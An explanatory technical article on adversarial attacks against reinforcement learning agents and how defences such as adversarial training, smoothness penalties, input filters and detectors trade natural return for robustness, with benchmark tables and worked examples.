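# Trade-offs between defences and agent performance in security-hardened reinforcement learning

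## What does it mean to attack or defend a reinforcement learning agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Engineers have used it to build systems that play board and video games, drive vehicles and manage power networks. An attacker can interfere with an agent by corrupting what it perceives, what it does or what it learns from. Researchers have proposed many defences, but these often lower the reward the agent earns when nobody is attacking it, or increase the training it needs.

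The usual mathematical model of the agent's task is the Markov decision process. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, define it by five components: a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Take an agent that drives a car round a simulated track. The state is everything about the present moment that bears on what happens next, such as the car's position, speed and heading. The actions are steering, accelerating and braking. The transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state, and they depend only on the current state and action (this is what "Markov" means). The reward is a number that the agent receives after each step. *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which ran experiments in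 the driving simulator TORCS, used this one:

reward = speed × cos(α) − speed × trackpos

Here α is the car's heading angle and trackpos is its distance from the centre line, so the agent gets the most reward by driving fast and straight along the middle of the road.

A policy is the rule, sometimes random, by which the agent picks an action in each state. The return is the discounted sum of rewards over an episode, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Experimenters often report the undiscounted sum instead. The value function V(s) is a policy's expected return from state s, and the Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected return when the first action is fixed as a and the policy chooses the rest. In an ordinary Markov decision process, at least one policy has the highest possible value in every state, and the aim of learning is to get close to it.

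The agent does not know the transition probabilities and has to learn from experience. It is more sample-efficient if it needs less interaction with the environment to reach a given return. Extra laps in a simulator take only computing time, but Chi and colleagues point to clinical trials, autonomous systems and online advertising, where data are expensive, slow or risky to collect. In those settings, a defence that doubles the required experience has a serious drawback even if the final policy drives just as well.

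### Where an attacker can act

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) splits each time step into four exchanges, any of which an attacker can corrupt. First, the environment enters a state, which an attacker can change, for example by putting an obstacle in front of a self-driving car. The agent then receives an observation, such as a camera image, which an attacker can alter without changing the road. Next, the agent sends an action, which an attacker can replace before it reaches the steering. Finally, the agent receives a reward, which an attacker can falsify.

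*Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (2025) notes that disturbances similar to an attacker's changes to the environment also arise by accident, when an agent works in a different environment from the one it trained in.

Attackers can also exploit an agent's interactions with other agents. *SoK* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2023), a survey of attacks on multi-agent systems, distinguishes two ways of abusing communication. If cars exchange road reports by radio, an attacker may intercept and rewrite a genuine report, or join the exchange and send misleading reports of its own. A hostile driver can also provoke mistakes by the way it drives, without tampering with anything. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recounts how a player with an adversarial policy easily beat a well-trained opponent in a zero-sum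 game, where one player's gain is the other's loss.

When an attack happens matters as much as its route. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, reserves "poisoning" for attacks during training, when the attacker controls some of the data or the model's parameters. It calls feeding altered inputs to a trained model "evasion". Falsified rewards belong mainly to training, because a policy that has stopped learning does not use rewards, so changing them does not affect how it drives.

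Poisoning can be subtle. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack by Sarkar and colleagues that delays rewards or omits some of them. Random delays and omissions reduced agents learning Atari games to near-random play, and a targeted version made agents take the attacker's chosen action in 75% of the targeted states. Backdoor attacks span both stages, because the attacker plants a trigger during training and presents it later. Until then the agent performs normally, so ordinary testing does not reveal the fault.

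### The threat model

A claim that an agent is robust has a definite meaning only relative to a threat model, a description of what the attacker can change, how much and how often they can change it, and what they know.

The first item comes from the routes above, and the second is the perturbation budget, written ε. For observations, the most common convention lets the attacker shift every number in the observation by at most ε. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023), for example, uses the set of all observations within ε of the true one in this sense. With a budget of 0.1, a driving agent that reads its distance from the centre line in metres might receive any value within ten centimetres of the true distance. Other conventions limit the total change across all the numbers, so the same ε allows a quite different set of changes.

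The third item is frequency. The attacker may alter every observation or only a few, and fewer alterations are harder to notice. The fourth is knowledge, which ranges from white-box attacks, where the attacker knows the model and how it was trained, to black-box attacks, where the attacker knows little or nothing and may only be able to submit inputs and watch the outputs. Vassilev and colleagues concede that the white-box assumption is very strong, but they defend it because it tests a system against the worst adversary it could face, including one who knows which defences are in place.

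An early experiment shows how the four items fit together. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) were the first to attack trained policies with small changes to their inputs. They trained agents on four Atari games with three learning algorithms, then altered every frame, using a fast approximation to shift each pixel in the direction most likely to turn the policy away from its preferred action. With pixel brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.001 per pixel often cut performance by half or more. Ordinary 8-bit images store brightness in steps of about 0.004, so saving the frame as one erases the change. The small size of the change makes the result striking but also limits it, because the attack has to enter after the image has been digitised and rescaled.

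The same experiment shows how much the definition of ε matters. Each input held four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. When Huang and colleagues limited the total change instead of the change per pixel, an average of 0.001 per number allowed a total change of about 28, enough to turn about 28 pixel values from black to white. In Pong, one such attack drew a fake ball below the real one. The team also tried black-box attacks, computing the changes on a separately trained policy and applying them to the target. These attacks did less damage, but the damage was still considerable in most games.

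### Why one bad action matters

When a driving agent steers the wrong way, it changes its own later inputs, whereas an image classifier that mislabels one picture can still label the next one correctly. The agent may also arrive somewhere it rarely visited in training, where its policy is poor even without further interference.

The discount factor γ gives a rough measure of the damage from a single steering error. Suppose each step on the track earns a reward of 1 and a crash ends all further reward. Driving forever without a crash gives a return of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99. A fatal steering error on the first step therefore reduces the return by up to 100 times the reward for that step.

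*Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a method that predicts how far an attack would push a car off its intended course and attacks only when the predicted deviation is large. In the driving simulator TORCS, it identified critical moments with 81.5% accuracy, and a single-step attack at such a moment usually caused a collision or loss of control. Agents can recover from many errors, however. In Pong, the same method needed at least two steps to make the paddle miss the ball, and a car that drifts slightly on an empty straight can steer back. The average damage per altered observation is therefore a poor measure of how much damage a well-timed attack can do.

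### Families of defence

Adversarial training exposes the agent to attacks while it learns. The attacker may be a fixed procedure that perturbs observations, or a second agent that learns alongside the first and earns reward when the first fails. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) alternates between training an adversary against the current policy and training the policy against that adversary.

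Smoothness penalties are meant to make the policy less sensitive to small changes in the observation. The designer adds a term to the training objective that grows when such a change greatly alters the chosen action. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) added this kind of term to three standard learning algorithms and, in some environments, consistently improved on the baseline. A related approach constrains the network itself so that its output can change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input.

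Input filters clean up an agent's observations without changing its trained policy. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026), a software library and benchmark, includes one filter that averages the last three observations and another that rounds each reading to one of 16 levels. Neither requires retraining, but both distort the observations even when there is no attack. In driving, for example, an averaged position lags behind the true one, and a rounded position hides small drifts.

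Detectors look for signs of tampering and then trigger a response. The one in *RoAd-RL* compares each observation with recent statistics and replaces any suspicious one with the last that seemed normal. Other detectors monitor the agent's actions for patterns that differ from its behaviour before deployment. The main drawback is false alarms, because a real emergency on the road also looks unusual.

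Certified methods prove a lower limit on performance that holds for every attack within a stated budget, including attacks nobody has yet devised. The proof usually relies on further assumptions about the agent or its environment.

Poisoning-robust learning protects the training process. One method that Wu and colleagues describe handles falsified or noisy rewards by modelling how often each true reward appears as some other value, then correcting the observed rewards so that they are right on average. The corrections help only as far as that model is accurate.

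The methods vary partly because the defender's problem is hard. McMahan and colleagues prove that attacking a fixed policy is itself a Markov decision process, which the attacker can solve with standard reinforcement learning. Finding the best defence is NP-hard in general when an attacker can tamper with observations, so no known efficient method solves every case. Practical defences in that setting are mostly approximations.

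### Natural, attacked and worst-case return

Three quantities describe how well a defended agent performs. Natural return is what it earns when nobody attacks. Attacked return is what it earns under one stated attack. Worst-case return is the lowest return that any attack within the threat model can force. A designer who cares only about the worst case looks for the policy π that solves

max over π of min over δ of J(π, δ)

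where δ ranges over the permitted attacks and J is the expected return.

A defence can raise some of these quantities and lower others. The figures below are invented for the driving agent. The stated attack is random sensor noise, but the threat model also permits carefully aimed changes of the same size.

| Driving agent | Natural return | Attacked return (random noise) | Worst-case return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
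| Undefended, fast and close to the barriers | 100 | 70 | 10 |
| Same policy, observations averaged over three steps | 92 | 90 | 5 |
| Retrained to drive slower and leave more room | 85 | 80 | 60 |

Averaging cancels most of the random noise, so the return under that noise rises from 70 to 90. It also makes the car react late, which lowers the return by 8 points when there is no attack and gives a skilled attacker slightly more to exploit. Retraining helps less against noise and lowers the return without an attack even more, but it raises the worst-case return sixfold. Someone who tested only with random noise would choose averaging and make the agent slightly more vulnerable to a skilled attacker.

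Testers can measure attacked return simply by running the attack and adding up the rewards. They cannot measure worst-case return this way because no experiment can try every permitted attack. The lowest return testers have forced is therefore an upper bound on the worst case, and a better attack may lower that bound. A certificate provides a lower bound, so the true value lies between the two.

An attack does not have to lower the agent's return. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment by Hussenot and colleagues in the game Space Invaders, in which altered frames forced a weaker agent to follow a policy chosen by the attacker, and its score rose to nearly that of a much stronger agent. A high return under attack can therefore mean that the attack was weak or had another purpose, so crediting the defence requires a comparison with the undefended agent under the same attack. When Mohan and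 colleagues ran 192 combinations of attack and defence on agents that landed a simulated spacecraft or drove on a simulated highway, some commonly used filters did more harm than the attacks they were meant to stop.

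## How much performance do defences cost in measured tests?

An input filter's effect on performance is the easiest to measure, because a tester can run the same trained agent with and without the filter. Mohan and colleagues did this with six agents, one for each combination of three standard learning algorithms and two tasks. The tasks were LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft and observes eight numbers, and Highway, where it drives through traffic and observes 25. The algorithms were DQN, which learns a Q-function and takes the action with the highest value; PPO, which adjusts a policy in small steps using fresh experience; and SAC, which learns a policy and a Q-function together and reuses old experience.

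### Filters in front of a trained agent

Mohan and colleagues attacked the agents' observations with three methods. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Huang and colleagues used on Atari games, takes a single step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes ten smaller steps and recomputes the most damaging direction each time. JSMA changes only the two most influential numbers at each iteration. For every combination of agent, attack and filter, the team ran 600 episodes, with 40 for each of three random seeds at each of five perturbation budgets (0, 0.005, 0.01, 0.025 and 0.05).

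They condensed each set of 600 episodes into one score. To compute it, plot the return against ε, measure the area under the curve, and divide by the area for the same agent with no attack and no filter:

score = area under the tested return–ε curve ÷ area under the clean return–ε curve

A hypothetical agent might earn 200 with no attack (ε = 0) and 190, 180, 140 and 100 at the other four budgets. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area under the curve of 7.3. The clean agent earns 200 throughout, for an area of 200 × 0.05 = 10, so the score is 0.73. Because the budgets are unevenly spaced, the return at ε = 0 gets only 5% of the weight in the score, while the returns at the two largest budgets together get 65%.

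A score of 1 means the agent earned as much as it did with no attack and no filter (its clean return), and a higher score means it earned more. A negative score means its average return was negative although its clean return was positive, which can happen in LunarLander because the agent loses points for crashing. Mohan and colleagues interpret a negative score as a sign that the filter alone does more harm than any of the attacks. None of the undefended scores fell below 0.59, which supports that interpretation.

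These are four of the 18 pairings of agent and attack:

| Filter | LunarLander DQN under FGSM | LunarLander SAC under PGD | Highway DQN under FGSM | Highway SAC under FGSM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No filter | 0.793 | 0.590 | 0.969 | 1.002 |
| Averaging (smoothing) | 0.805 | 0.752 | 0.964 | 0.541 |
| Median | 0.794 | 0.656 | 0.953 | 0.530 |
| Added noise | 0.728 | 0.556 | 0.965 | 1.001 |
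| Rounding (feature squeezing) | 0.547 | 0.346 | 0.933 | 0.987 |
| Outlier clipping | −0.453 | −0.846 | 0.983 | 0.318 |
| Detector | −2.018 | −0.634 | 0.979 | 0.153 |

For the DQN agent landing a spacecraft, the FGSM attack lowered the score by about a fifth. Averaging the last three observations raised it by 0.012, which may well be chance, since Mohan and colleagues give no error bars. Rounding lowered the score by a further 0.246, more than the attack had. The detector did far worse, with a score of −2.018, or about −550 per landing if the agent's clean return was near 273, its best average during training.

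Averaging did better for the SAC agent under PGD, the most damaging attack on LunarLander. It raised the score from 0.590 to 0.752, recovering about 40% of the loss caused by the attack.

All these scores combine the harm done by the attack with the harm done by the filter. The benchmark also includes runs with filters and no attack, which would separate the two, but Mohan and colleagues leave them out of their table of results. The SAC agent's highway scores approximate those missing figures, because the attacks had no effect on it. Undefended, it scored between 1.002 and 1.004 under all three attacks. With averaging it scored between 0.530 and 0.547, so nearly all of that loss must come from the filter. The detector lowered its score by about 85%. Added noise and rounding lowered it almost not at all, although rounding greatly reduced performance on LunarLander.

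Averaging raised the score in six of the 18 pairings, lowered it in nine and left it unchanged in three. These results do not fit well with the claim in the paper's abstract that temporal smoothing "consistently achieves strong performance". They better support the narrower claim in the body of the paper, that averaging is the most reliable filter on LunarLander.

The SAC agent may have resisted attacks on the highway partly because ε was defined differently for it. For agents that choose from a fixed list of actions, such as DQN, ε limited the change to each number. For agents with continuous actions, such as SAC, it limited the total change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Spread evenly over 25 numbers, a total of 0.05 allows a change of only 0.01 in each. The SAC agent therefore faced a much milder attack than the DQN agent on the same road, so comparing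 them at equal ε gives little evidence about which is more robust.

The results for the two PPO agents are the least informative. The highway agent scored exactly 1.000 in all 21 result cells, even with the detector that severely degraded the SAC agent's performance. A policy that took the same action whatever it observed would produce that pattern. Mohan and colleagues describe the LunarLander agent as operating near a random baseline. It scored 1.282 to 1.471 under attack with no filter, which they attribute to small perturbations acting as helpful noise. Its weak baseline also gives the scores a small denominator, which exaggerates every change, and with outlier clipping its scores fell below −16.

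The benchmark as a whole has other limits. Both tasks are small. The three seeds vary the test episodes but not the training, so each row describes one trained agent, and a second training run might rank the filters differently. The attacks also appear to ignore the filters. In the published software, an attack receives the observation, the policy and settings such as ε, but not the filter. An attacker who knew about the averaging could hold a perturbation steady for three steps so that the average did not dilute it. The scores therefore probably overstate how well the filters protect the agent. The performance loss on clean observations is not affected in this way, because it does not depend on what an attacker knows.

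### Agents trained to withstand attacks

Adversarial training and smoothness penalties change the policy itself, so measuring their effect on performance requires training one agent with the defence and another without it. Differences in tuning and luck also affect the two agents' scores. Most tests use MuJoCo, a physics simulator whose standard tasks reward a simulated body for moving forward. Among these bodies, Hopper has one leg, Walker2d and HalfCheetah have two, and Ant has four.

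*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest losses in these tests. It compares ordinary training with training that maximises return against the strongest attacker. Natural return fell from 3,081 to 2,101 on Hopper (32%), from 4,662 to 2,095 on Walker2d (about 55%), from 5,048 to 1,412 on HalfCheetah (72%) and from 5,381 to 1,709 on Ant (68%).

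The defence that caused this loss also protected the agents. Li and colleagues ran six attacks on each agent and recorded the lowest return, which rose from −3,107 to 1,648 on Ant and from 79 to 1,001 on Hopper. On Ant, the defended agent scored almost as well under attack as it did without an attack.

In Hopper, the defended agent earned a return of 3,156 under one of the weaker attacks, about 50% more than its natural return of 2,101. It could evidently hop better than it did without an attack, so at least some of the lost return was not necessary for robustness. The comparison also uses the plainest version of this kind of training, which Li and colleagues use as the baseline for their own method, BARPO. BARPO varies the attacker's strength during training, and they report that it does consistently better. Their percentages are therefore best read as the performance lost with a crude defence.

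The most thorough recent comparison of defences is by Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*. They reimplemented five earlier methods and added their own, all on top of PPO, with the same network size and 2 million training steps each. SA-Reg is the smoothness penalty from the 2020 work on state observations, usually called SA-PPO when combined with PPO. Radial trains against a bound on the loss that a permitted perturbation could cause. SA-ATLA trains the agent against a learned attacker, and PA-ATLA does the same with an attacker that picks a harmful action and then looks for an observation that would trigger it. WocaR-RL learns an estimate of worst-case return and trains the policy to raise it. The new method, Advis, estimates worst-case return by reweighting experience already collected during ordinary training.

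They then attacked every agent with 2,328 learned attackers, trained using three kinds of attack with many different settings. In the table, "attacked" is the return under the attacker that did the most damage. Each figure averages the middle half of the episodes, excluding the best and worst quarters. The budgets were 0.15 for HalfCheetah, 0.075 for Hopper and 0.05 for Walker2d.

| Method | HalfCheetah natural | HalfCheetah attacked | Hopper natural | Hopper attacked | Walker2d natural | Walker2d attacked |
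| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SA-Reg | 4,903 | 3,796 | 3,555 | 1,129 | 6,129 | 401 |
| Radial | 4,054 | 4,028 | 3,487 | 859 | 3,114 | 543 |
| SA-ATLA | 5,401 | 343 | 3,261 | 869 | 6,132 | 222 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 | 1,934 | 3,106 | 615 | 5,781 | 1,624 |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 | −89 | 3,317 | 596 | 6,403 | 185 |
| Advis | 4,781 | 4,111 | 2,600 | 1,569 | 4,627 | 2,155 |

Advis has the highest attacked return on all three tasks, but its natural return is lower than the best method's by 16% on HalfCheetah, 27% on Hopper and 28% on Walker2d. WocaR-RL has the highest natural return on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, but the lowest attacked return on every task.

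However, giving up natural return does not guarantee protection. On Walker2d, Radial earns about half as much as WocaR-RL when there is no attack, and only 543 under attack. The trade-off for a given defence also varies by task. SA-Reg has the best natural return and the second-best attacked return on Hopper, but on Walker2d it loses over 90% of its return under the strongest attack.

Some of the gaps are too small to rely on. Under attack, Advis beats Radial on HalfCheetah by 83 points, but the standard deviations are 729 and 533. On Walker2d, the standard deviation of Advis's attacked return is 1,463, over two thirds of the return.

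The table has no row for an undefended agent, and one from another paper would not be a reliable baseline. Li and colleagues' ordinary agent earned 3,081 on Hopper, which is less than the natural return of five of the six defended agents in the table. But the two teams trained and tuned their agents separately, which could easily explain the difference.

Results for WocaR-RL differ widely between papers. On HalfCheetah with the same budget, *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) reported a natural return of 6,032 and a lowest attacked return of 4,269, while Andam and colleagues reported 5,666 and −89. Andam and colleagues used a new implementation, left out the additional smoothness penalty that earlier work had added to other methods, and used many more attackers. The published figures do not show which of these differences mattered most.

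The choice of attacker can matter as much as the choice of defence. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) tests Robust-PPO, a defended Walker2d agent with a natural return of 4,323. Two learned attackers trained with PPO reduced its return only to 4,101 and 3,967, which alone would suggest that the agent was nearly immune. The same two attackers reduced it to 293 and 281 when trained with SAC.

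In the same comparison, an ATLA agent, trained against a learned attacker, had a natural return of 3,948, only about 9% below Robust-PPO's. Its lowest return under attack was 2,359, compared with 281 for Robust-PPO, but it needed 10 million environment steps of training rather than 5 million.

### Defences that raise natural return

Defences do not always reduce performance in tests. In a 2023 preprint, Standen and colleagues tabulated defences against attacks on trained agents and noted how each affected performance. Of the 28 rows in their tables, ten record a positive effect, three a negative one and two a mixed one. The other 13 list the effect as not evaluated.

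Two of the ten positive rows should be left out of the count. One repeats DQWAE, which appears in two tables, so the 28 rows describe 27 defences. The other concerns a system that recognises objects from several viewpoints, which is not reinforcement learning. That leaves eight separate reinforcement learning defences with a reported benefit and three with a reported loss. The survey records only the direction of each effect, so it does not distinguish a gain of 1% from a gain of 50%.

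A defence can improve performance even when there is no attacker, but only if the policy would otherwise fall short of the optimum, as trained networks usually do. Li and colleagues show that ordinary training converges to a policy that no small adjustment improves, which need not be the best policy overall. A defence that pushes training away from such a policy may lead to a better one.

Defences can improve an agent's performance in several ways. Perturbations during training can make the agent try actions and visit states it would otherwise have missed. In RARL, one of the survey's positive entries, the agent trains against an opponent, which may expose it to awkward situations that ordinary training rarely produces. A penalty on abrupt changes in behaviour can stop a network from fitting accidental details of its training experience. DQWAE uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses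 each observation and then rebuilds it, and Standen and colleagues report that this improved on the original agent. They also list a filter that reduced performance because it masked part of the observation and removed information the agent needed.

Other gains come more from how the agents were compared than from the defence. A defended agent may score higher only because it trained for longer or its designers tuned it more carefully. A poor baseline is also easy to beat, and the PPO agent on LunarLander was poor enough that attacks improved its score.

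Liu and colleagues report one of the clearest improvements over other defences. Their agent has five policies and learns during use which one earns the most against the current attacker. On Walker2d, its return without an attack was 6,319, compared with 4,178 for the best of three earlier defences, and its return under the most damaging of four attacks was 5,803. On Hopper, its return without an attack was only 1% above that of the best rival. The comparison did not include an undefended agent, so it shows that this method loses less performance than the other defences but not whether it loses any. Training took about twice as long, and the agent could need several hundred episodes to settle on the right policy.

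The broadest evidence against a general loss of performance comes from *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which compared 14 robust methods with six standard ones under 220 kinds of disturbance, including sensor noise, changed friction, delays and deliberate attacks. It rescaled returns so that two fixed reference returns for each task became 0 and 100, and sorted the disturbances into four levels of severity. The robust methods scored higher on average at every level, by 10.3 points at the mildest and 5.1 at the harshest.

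The standard methods neither led nor came close when disturbances were mild, which suggests that robust training does not usually reduce natural return by much. The robust methods' advantage might still disappear when there is no disturbance. Many of the 14 methods also prepare an agent for changes in physics, such as a slippery floor, rather than for an attacker, and practising on many floors may simply make an agent better at walking.

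The pooled average also reflects differences other than the defences, because robust methods build on standard algorithms of varying strength and each method kept its own training procedure and budget. Chen and colleagues therefore also compared each robust method with the algorithm it was built on. Methods that learned by interacting with the environment often performed much better than that algorithm, while most of those that learned from a fixed set of recorded data performed about the same.

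### Costs that nobody measured

Of the 28 rows in the survey, 15 have a result, and two thirds of those are positive. That proportion applies to the 13 unevaluated rows only if the untested defences resemble the tested ones. The positive share of all 28 rows could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the 13 would have a positive effect, to 82%, if all of them would. The negative share could be anywhere from 11% to 57%.

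The published results may understate how much defences reduce performance. Researchers who expect their defence to lower natural return have less incentive to measure it than those who can report an improvement as a second success. Standen and colleagues also drew mainly on leading conferences, where papers usually present a method that worked. The gaps are largest for defences that alter or reject inputs, where four of six rows have no evaluation. Defences of these kinds greatly reduced performance in Mohan and colleagues' tests. Standen and colleagues ask that future work measure how each new defence affects an agent that is not under attack.

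Selection can hide performance losses even in a careful test. Andam and colleagues tried many settings for each method, discarded agents with poor natural return, and tested only the remaining agents against attackers. This is sensible for someone choosing an agent to deploy, but their table leaves out the settings at which a defence reduced natural return the most. A user who cannot run a similar search may lose more performance.

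A defence can also have drawbacks that return does not measure. Chen and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to open a drawer and counted how often it stayed within a joint-strain limit. Two of the methods each scored 99.6% on the task, but the one that trains under varied physical conditions and ignores the limit broke it in every episode, while the one that penalises uncertain safety outcomes stayed within it in 84% of episodes.

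## Why does a defended agent earn less when nobody attacks it?

Most defences against corrupted observations make the agent depend less on what it observes, so it loses return whenever its observations are correct and useful. In a very small task, this loss can be calculated exactly.

### A signal that may be false

Suppose a self-driving car reaches a stretch of road with a signal that shows either "clear" or "blocked". The road is clear 90% of the time, and the signal is always right unless someone tampers with it. Driving on earns a reward of 10 if the road is clear and −50 if it is blocked, while waiting earns 0.

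A car that obeys the signal earns 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average. If an attacker swaps the signals, the car waits when the road is clear and crashes when the road is blocked, so it earns 0.1 × (−50) = −5 on average. A car that ignores the signal and always goes earns 9 − 5 = 4 on average, with or without the attack.

There are also policies in between. Suppose the car always goes on "clear" and goes with probability y on "blocked". Then:

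natural return = 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 × y = 9 − 5y

attacked return = 0.9 × 10 × y − 0.1 × 50 = 9y − 5

| Probability of going on "blocked" (y) | Natural return | Attacked return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (obeys the signal) | 9 | −5 |
| 0.25 | 7.75 | −2.75 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.75 | 5.25 | 1.75 |
| 1 (ignores the signal) | 4 | 4 |

These points lie on the straight line attacked return = 11.2 − 1.8 × natural return, so each point of natural return that the designer gives up adds 1.8 points under attack. The car could also rely less on the signal by sometimes waiting on "clear", but this trade-off is worse, because it loses 1.8 points of natural return for each point gained under attack.

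The difference of 5 between obeying and ignoring the signal is the average penalty from the crashes that an untampered signal prevents. A car that is immune to tampering has to give up that whole benefit. It is also unsafe in the everyday sense, since it drives into a blocked road one time in ten.

### The state-adversarial Markov decision process

Zhang and colleagues introduced a general model of this situation, the state-adversarial Markov decision process, in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. It adds a perturbation set and an adversary to the ordinary Markov decision process. The perturbation set B(s) contains every observation that the attacker may show the agent when the true state is s, usually all those within the budget ε. The adversary is a function ν that picks one observation from this set, ν(s), for each state. The agent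 chooses action a with probability π(a | ν(s)), but the reward and the next state still depend on the true state.

For a fixed policy, the value under the strongest attacker satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) × [R(s, a) + γ × expected V(s′)]

where s′ is the next state. In each state, the attacker shows the observation that leads to the worst mix of actions, taking into account the attacks still to come.

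Choosing the policy is harder. In an ordinary Markov decision process, one policy can be best in every state because the agent can choose an action for each state separately. Under attack, the same observation may come from several true states, and the agent has to respond to all of them the same way.

Under attack, there may be no policy that is best in every state, as the signal example shows. Let x be the probability that the car goes on "clear" and y the probability that it goes on "blocked", and let the attacker show either signal at any time. When the road is clear, the attacker shows whichever signal makes the car less likely to go, so the worst-case value is 10 × min(x, y). When the road is blocked, the attacker shows whichever signal makes the car more likely to go, so the worst-case value is −50 × max(x, y). Always going is best in the first state and always waiting is best in the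 second, so no single policy is best in both.

Zhang and colleagues prove that some state-adversarial processes have no optimal stationary policy in this sense. A stationary policy applies the same rule at every step, based only on the current observation. The designer must therefore decide how much each state counts. If the designer weights the two road conditions by how often they occur, the best choice is always to go, with a worst-case return of 4.

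Memory can change the result. If the attacker swapped every signal, "blocked" would appear 90% of the time instead of 10%, and a car that kept count could notice the difference.

Zhang and colleagues also give an example with three states and two actions. The best policy without an attacker has a value of 100, but an attacker can reduce that to 0. A policy that ignores its observations and picks actions at random has a value of 50 with or without an attacker. As with the signal, the agent escapes the attack only by giving up information, which here halves its natural return.

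### From a bound to a smoothness penalty

An attacker who changes only observations can do harm only by changing what the agent does. Zhang and colleagues turn this into a limit on how much value a given policy can lose:

max over s of [natural V(s) − worst-case V(s)] ≤ α × max over s and ŝ in B(s) of D(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ))

α = 2 × [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × max |R|

Here D is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of action probabilities. D is 0 if the policy acts identically on both observations and 1 if it never takes the same action on both. When there are only two actions, D is the difference in the probability of going, which is 1 − y for a car that always goes on "clear".

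The signal task has no later steps, so γ is 0. The largest reward or penalty is 50, which makes α 100, so the bound on the loss in any state is 100 × (1 − y). The true loss is 10 × (1 − y) when the road is clear and 50 × (1 − y) when it is blocked, which is at most half the bound.

The bound is much less informative in long tasks. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, α is 19,802, but no policy can lose more than 200, because its value can only fall from 100 to −100. The bound is tighter than this limit only if the action probabilities differ by less than about 1% within every perturbation set. Few useful policies vary so little, so the bound is mainly useful as a guide to what training should discourage.

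The obvious step is to subtract the right-hand side, or something similar that is easier to compute, from the training objective:

objective = ordinary objective − κ × Σ over visited s of max over ŝ in B(s) of D(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ))

The designer chooses the weight κ. SA-PPO, the version for PPO, replaces total variation with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. The substitution is valid because total variation is never more than the square root of half the KL divergence. If the policy draws a steering angle from a bell curve with a fixed spread σ, the KL divergence is (difference in average angle)² ÷ 2σ², so the penalty grows with the square of that difference.

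SA-DQN needs a different form because a DQN agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value. For each state, the penalty is

max { max over ŝ in B(s) of [best Q(ŝ, a) among the other actions − Q(ŝ, a\*)], −c }

where a\* is the preferred action on the true observation and c is a small safety margin. The penalty pushes a\* to stay ahead of every other action across the perturbation set. Once it leads by c, the penalty stops pushing.

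Neither penalty depends on whether the action is good. The bound limits the gap between natural and worst-case return, and an agent can close that gap by doing equally badly in both conditions. For example, a car that always waits incurs no penalty but earns no reward.

With the signal, adding a total variation penalty gives the objective

9 − 5y − κ(1 − y) = (9 − κ) + (κ − 5)y

The best choice is y = 0 when κ is below 5, so the car obeys the signal as if there were no penalty, and y = 1 when κ is above 5, so the car ignores the signal. With a squared penalty, κ(1 − y)², the best y changes gradually, from 0.5 at κ = 5 to 0.9 at κ = 25.

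The same conflict arises in SA-DQN's Q-values. SA-DQN can remove the penalty entirely only by giving the same action the highest Q-value on both signals. But going is worth −50 when the signal is accurately "blocked" and 10 when it is accurately "clear", so at least one of its estimates would have to be wrong.

A smoothness penalty lowers natural return when states with overlapping perturbation sets need different actions. The sets can overlap when two sensor readings are up to 2ε apart, because the attacker can shift both readings to the midpoint. If a car must pass one obstacle on the left and a similar-looking one on the right, the penalty pulls the two steering angles towards their average, which points straight at the obstacle.

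A penalty can also spread the switch from one action to another over a wider range of observations than any single perturbation set covers. Suppose the probability of braking may change by at most 0.25 when the distance reading changes by 0.1 metres. Going from never braking to always braking then takes at least 0.4 metres, so the car will sometimes brake too early, sometimes brake too late, or both.

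Some designers limit how sharply the policy's actions may change between similar states everywhere, while others apply the limit only around the states the agent visits. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (Kobayashi and Yamanaka, 2026) reports that researchers moved from global to local limits because global smoothness left policies too little freedom to express different behaviours. A global limit applies even at the edge of an obstacle, where the agent's action should change sharply.

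A smoothness penalty can therefore lower natural return, but the loss may be small if few similar observations need different actions. In tests by Li and colleagues, SA-PPO's natural return was 14% higher than ordinary PPO's on Hopper, 5% higher on Walker2d, 5% lower on HalfCheetah and less than 1% lower on Ant. Its lowest return under six attacks was much higher than ordinary PPO's on all four tasks (2,355 compared with −3,107 on Ant, for example). A walking robot probably does not need very different joint movements for two nearly identical observations. Li and colleagues also tuned the penalty weight for each method, which would tend to avoid weights that seriously damage performance.

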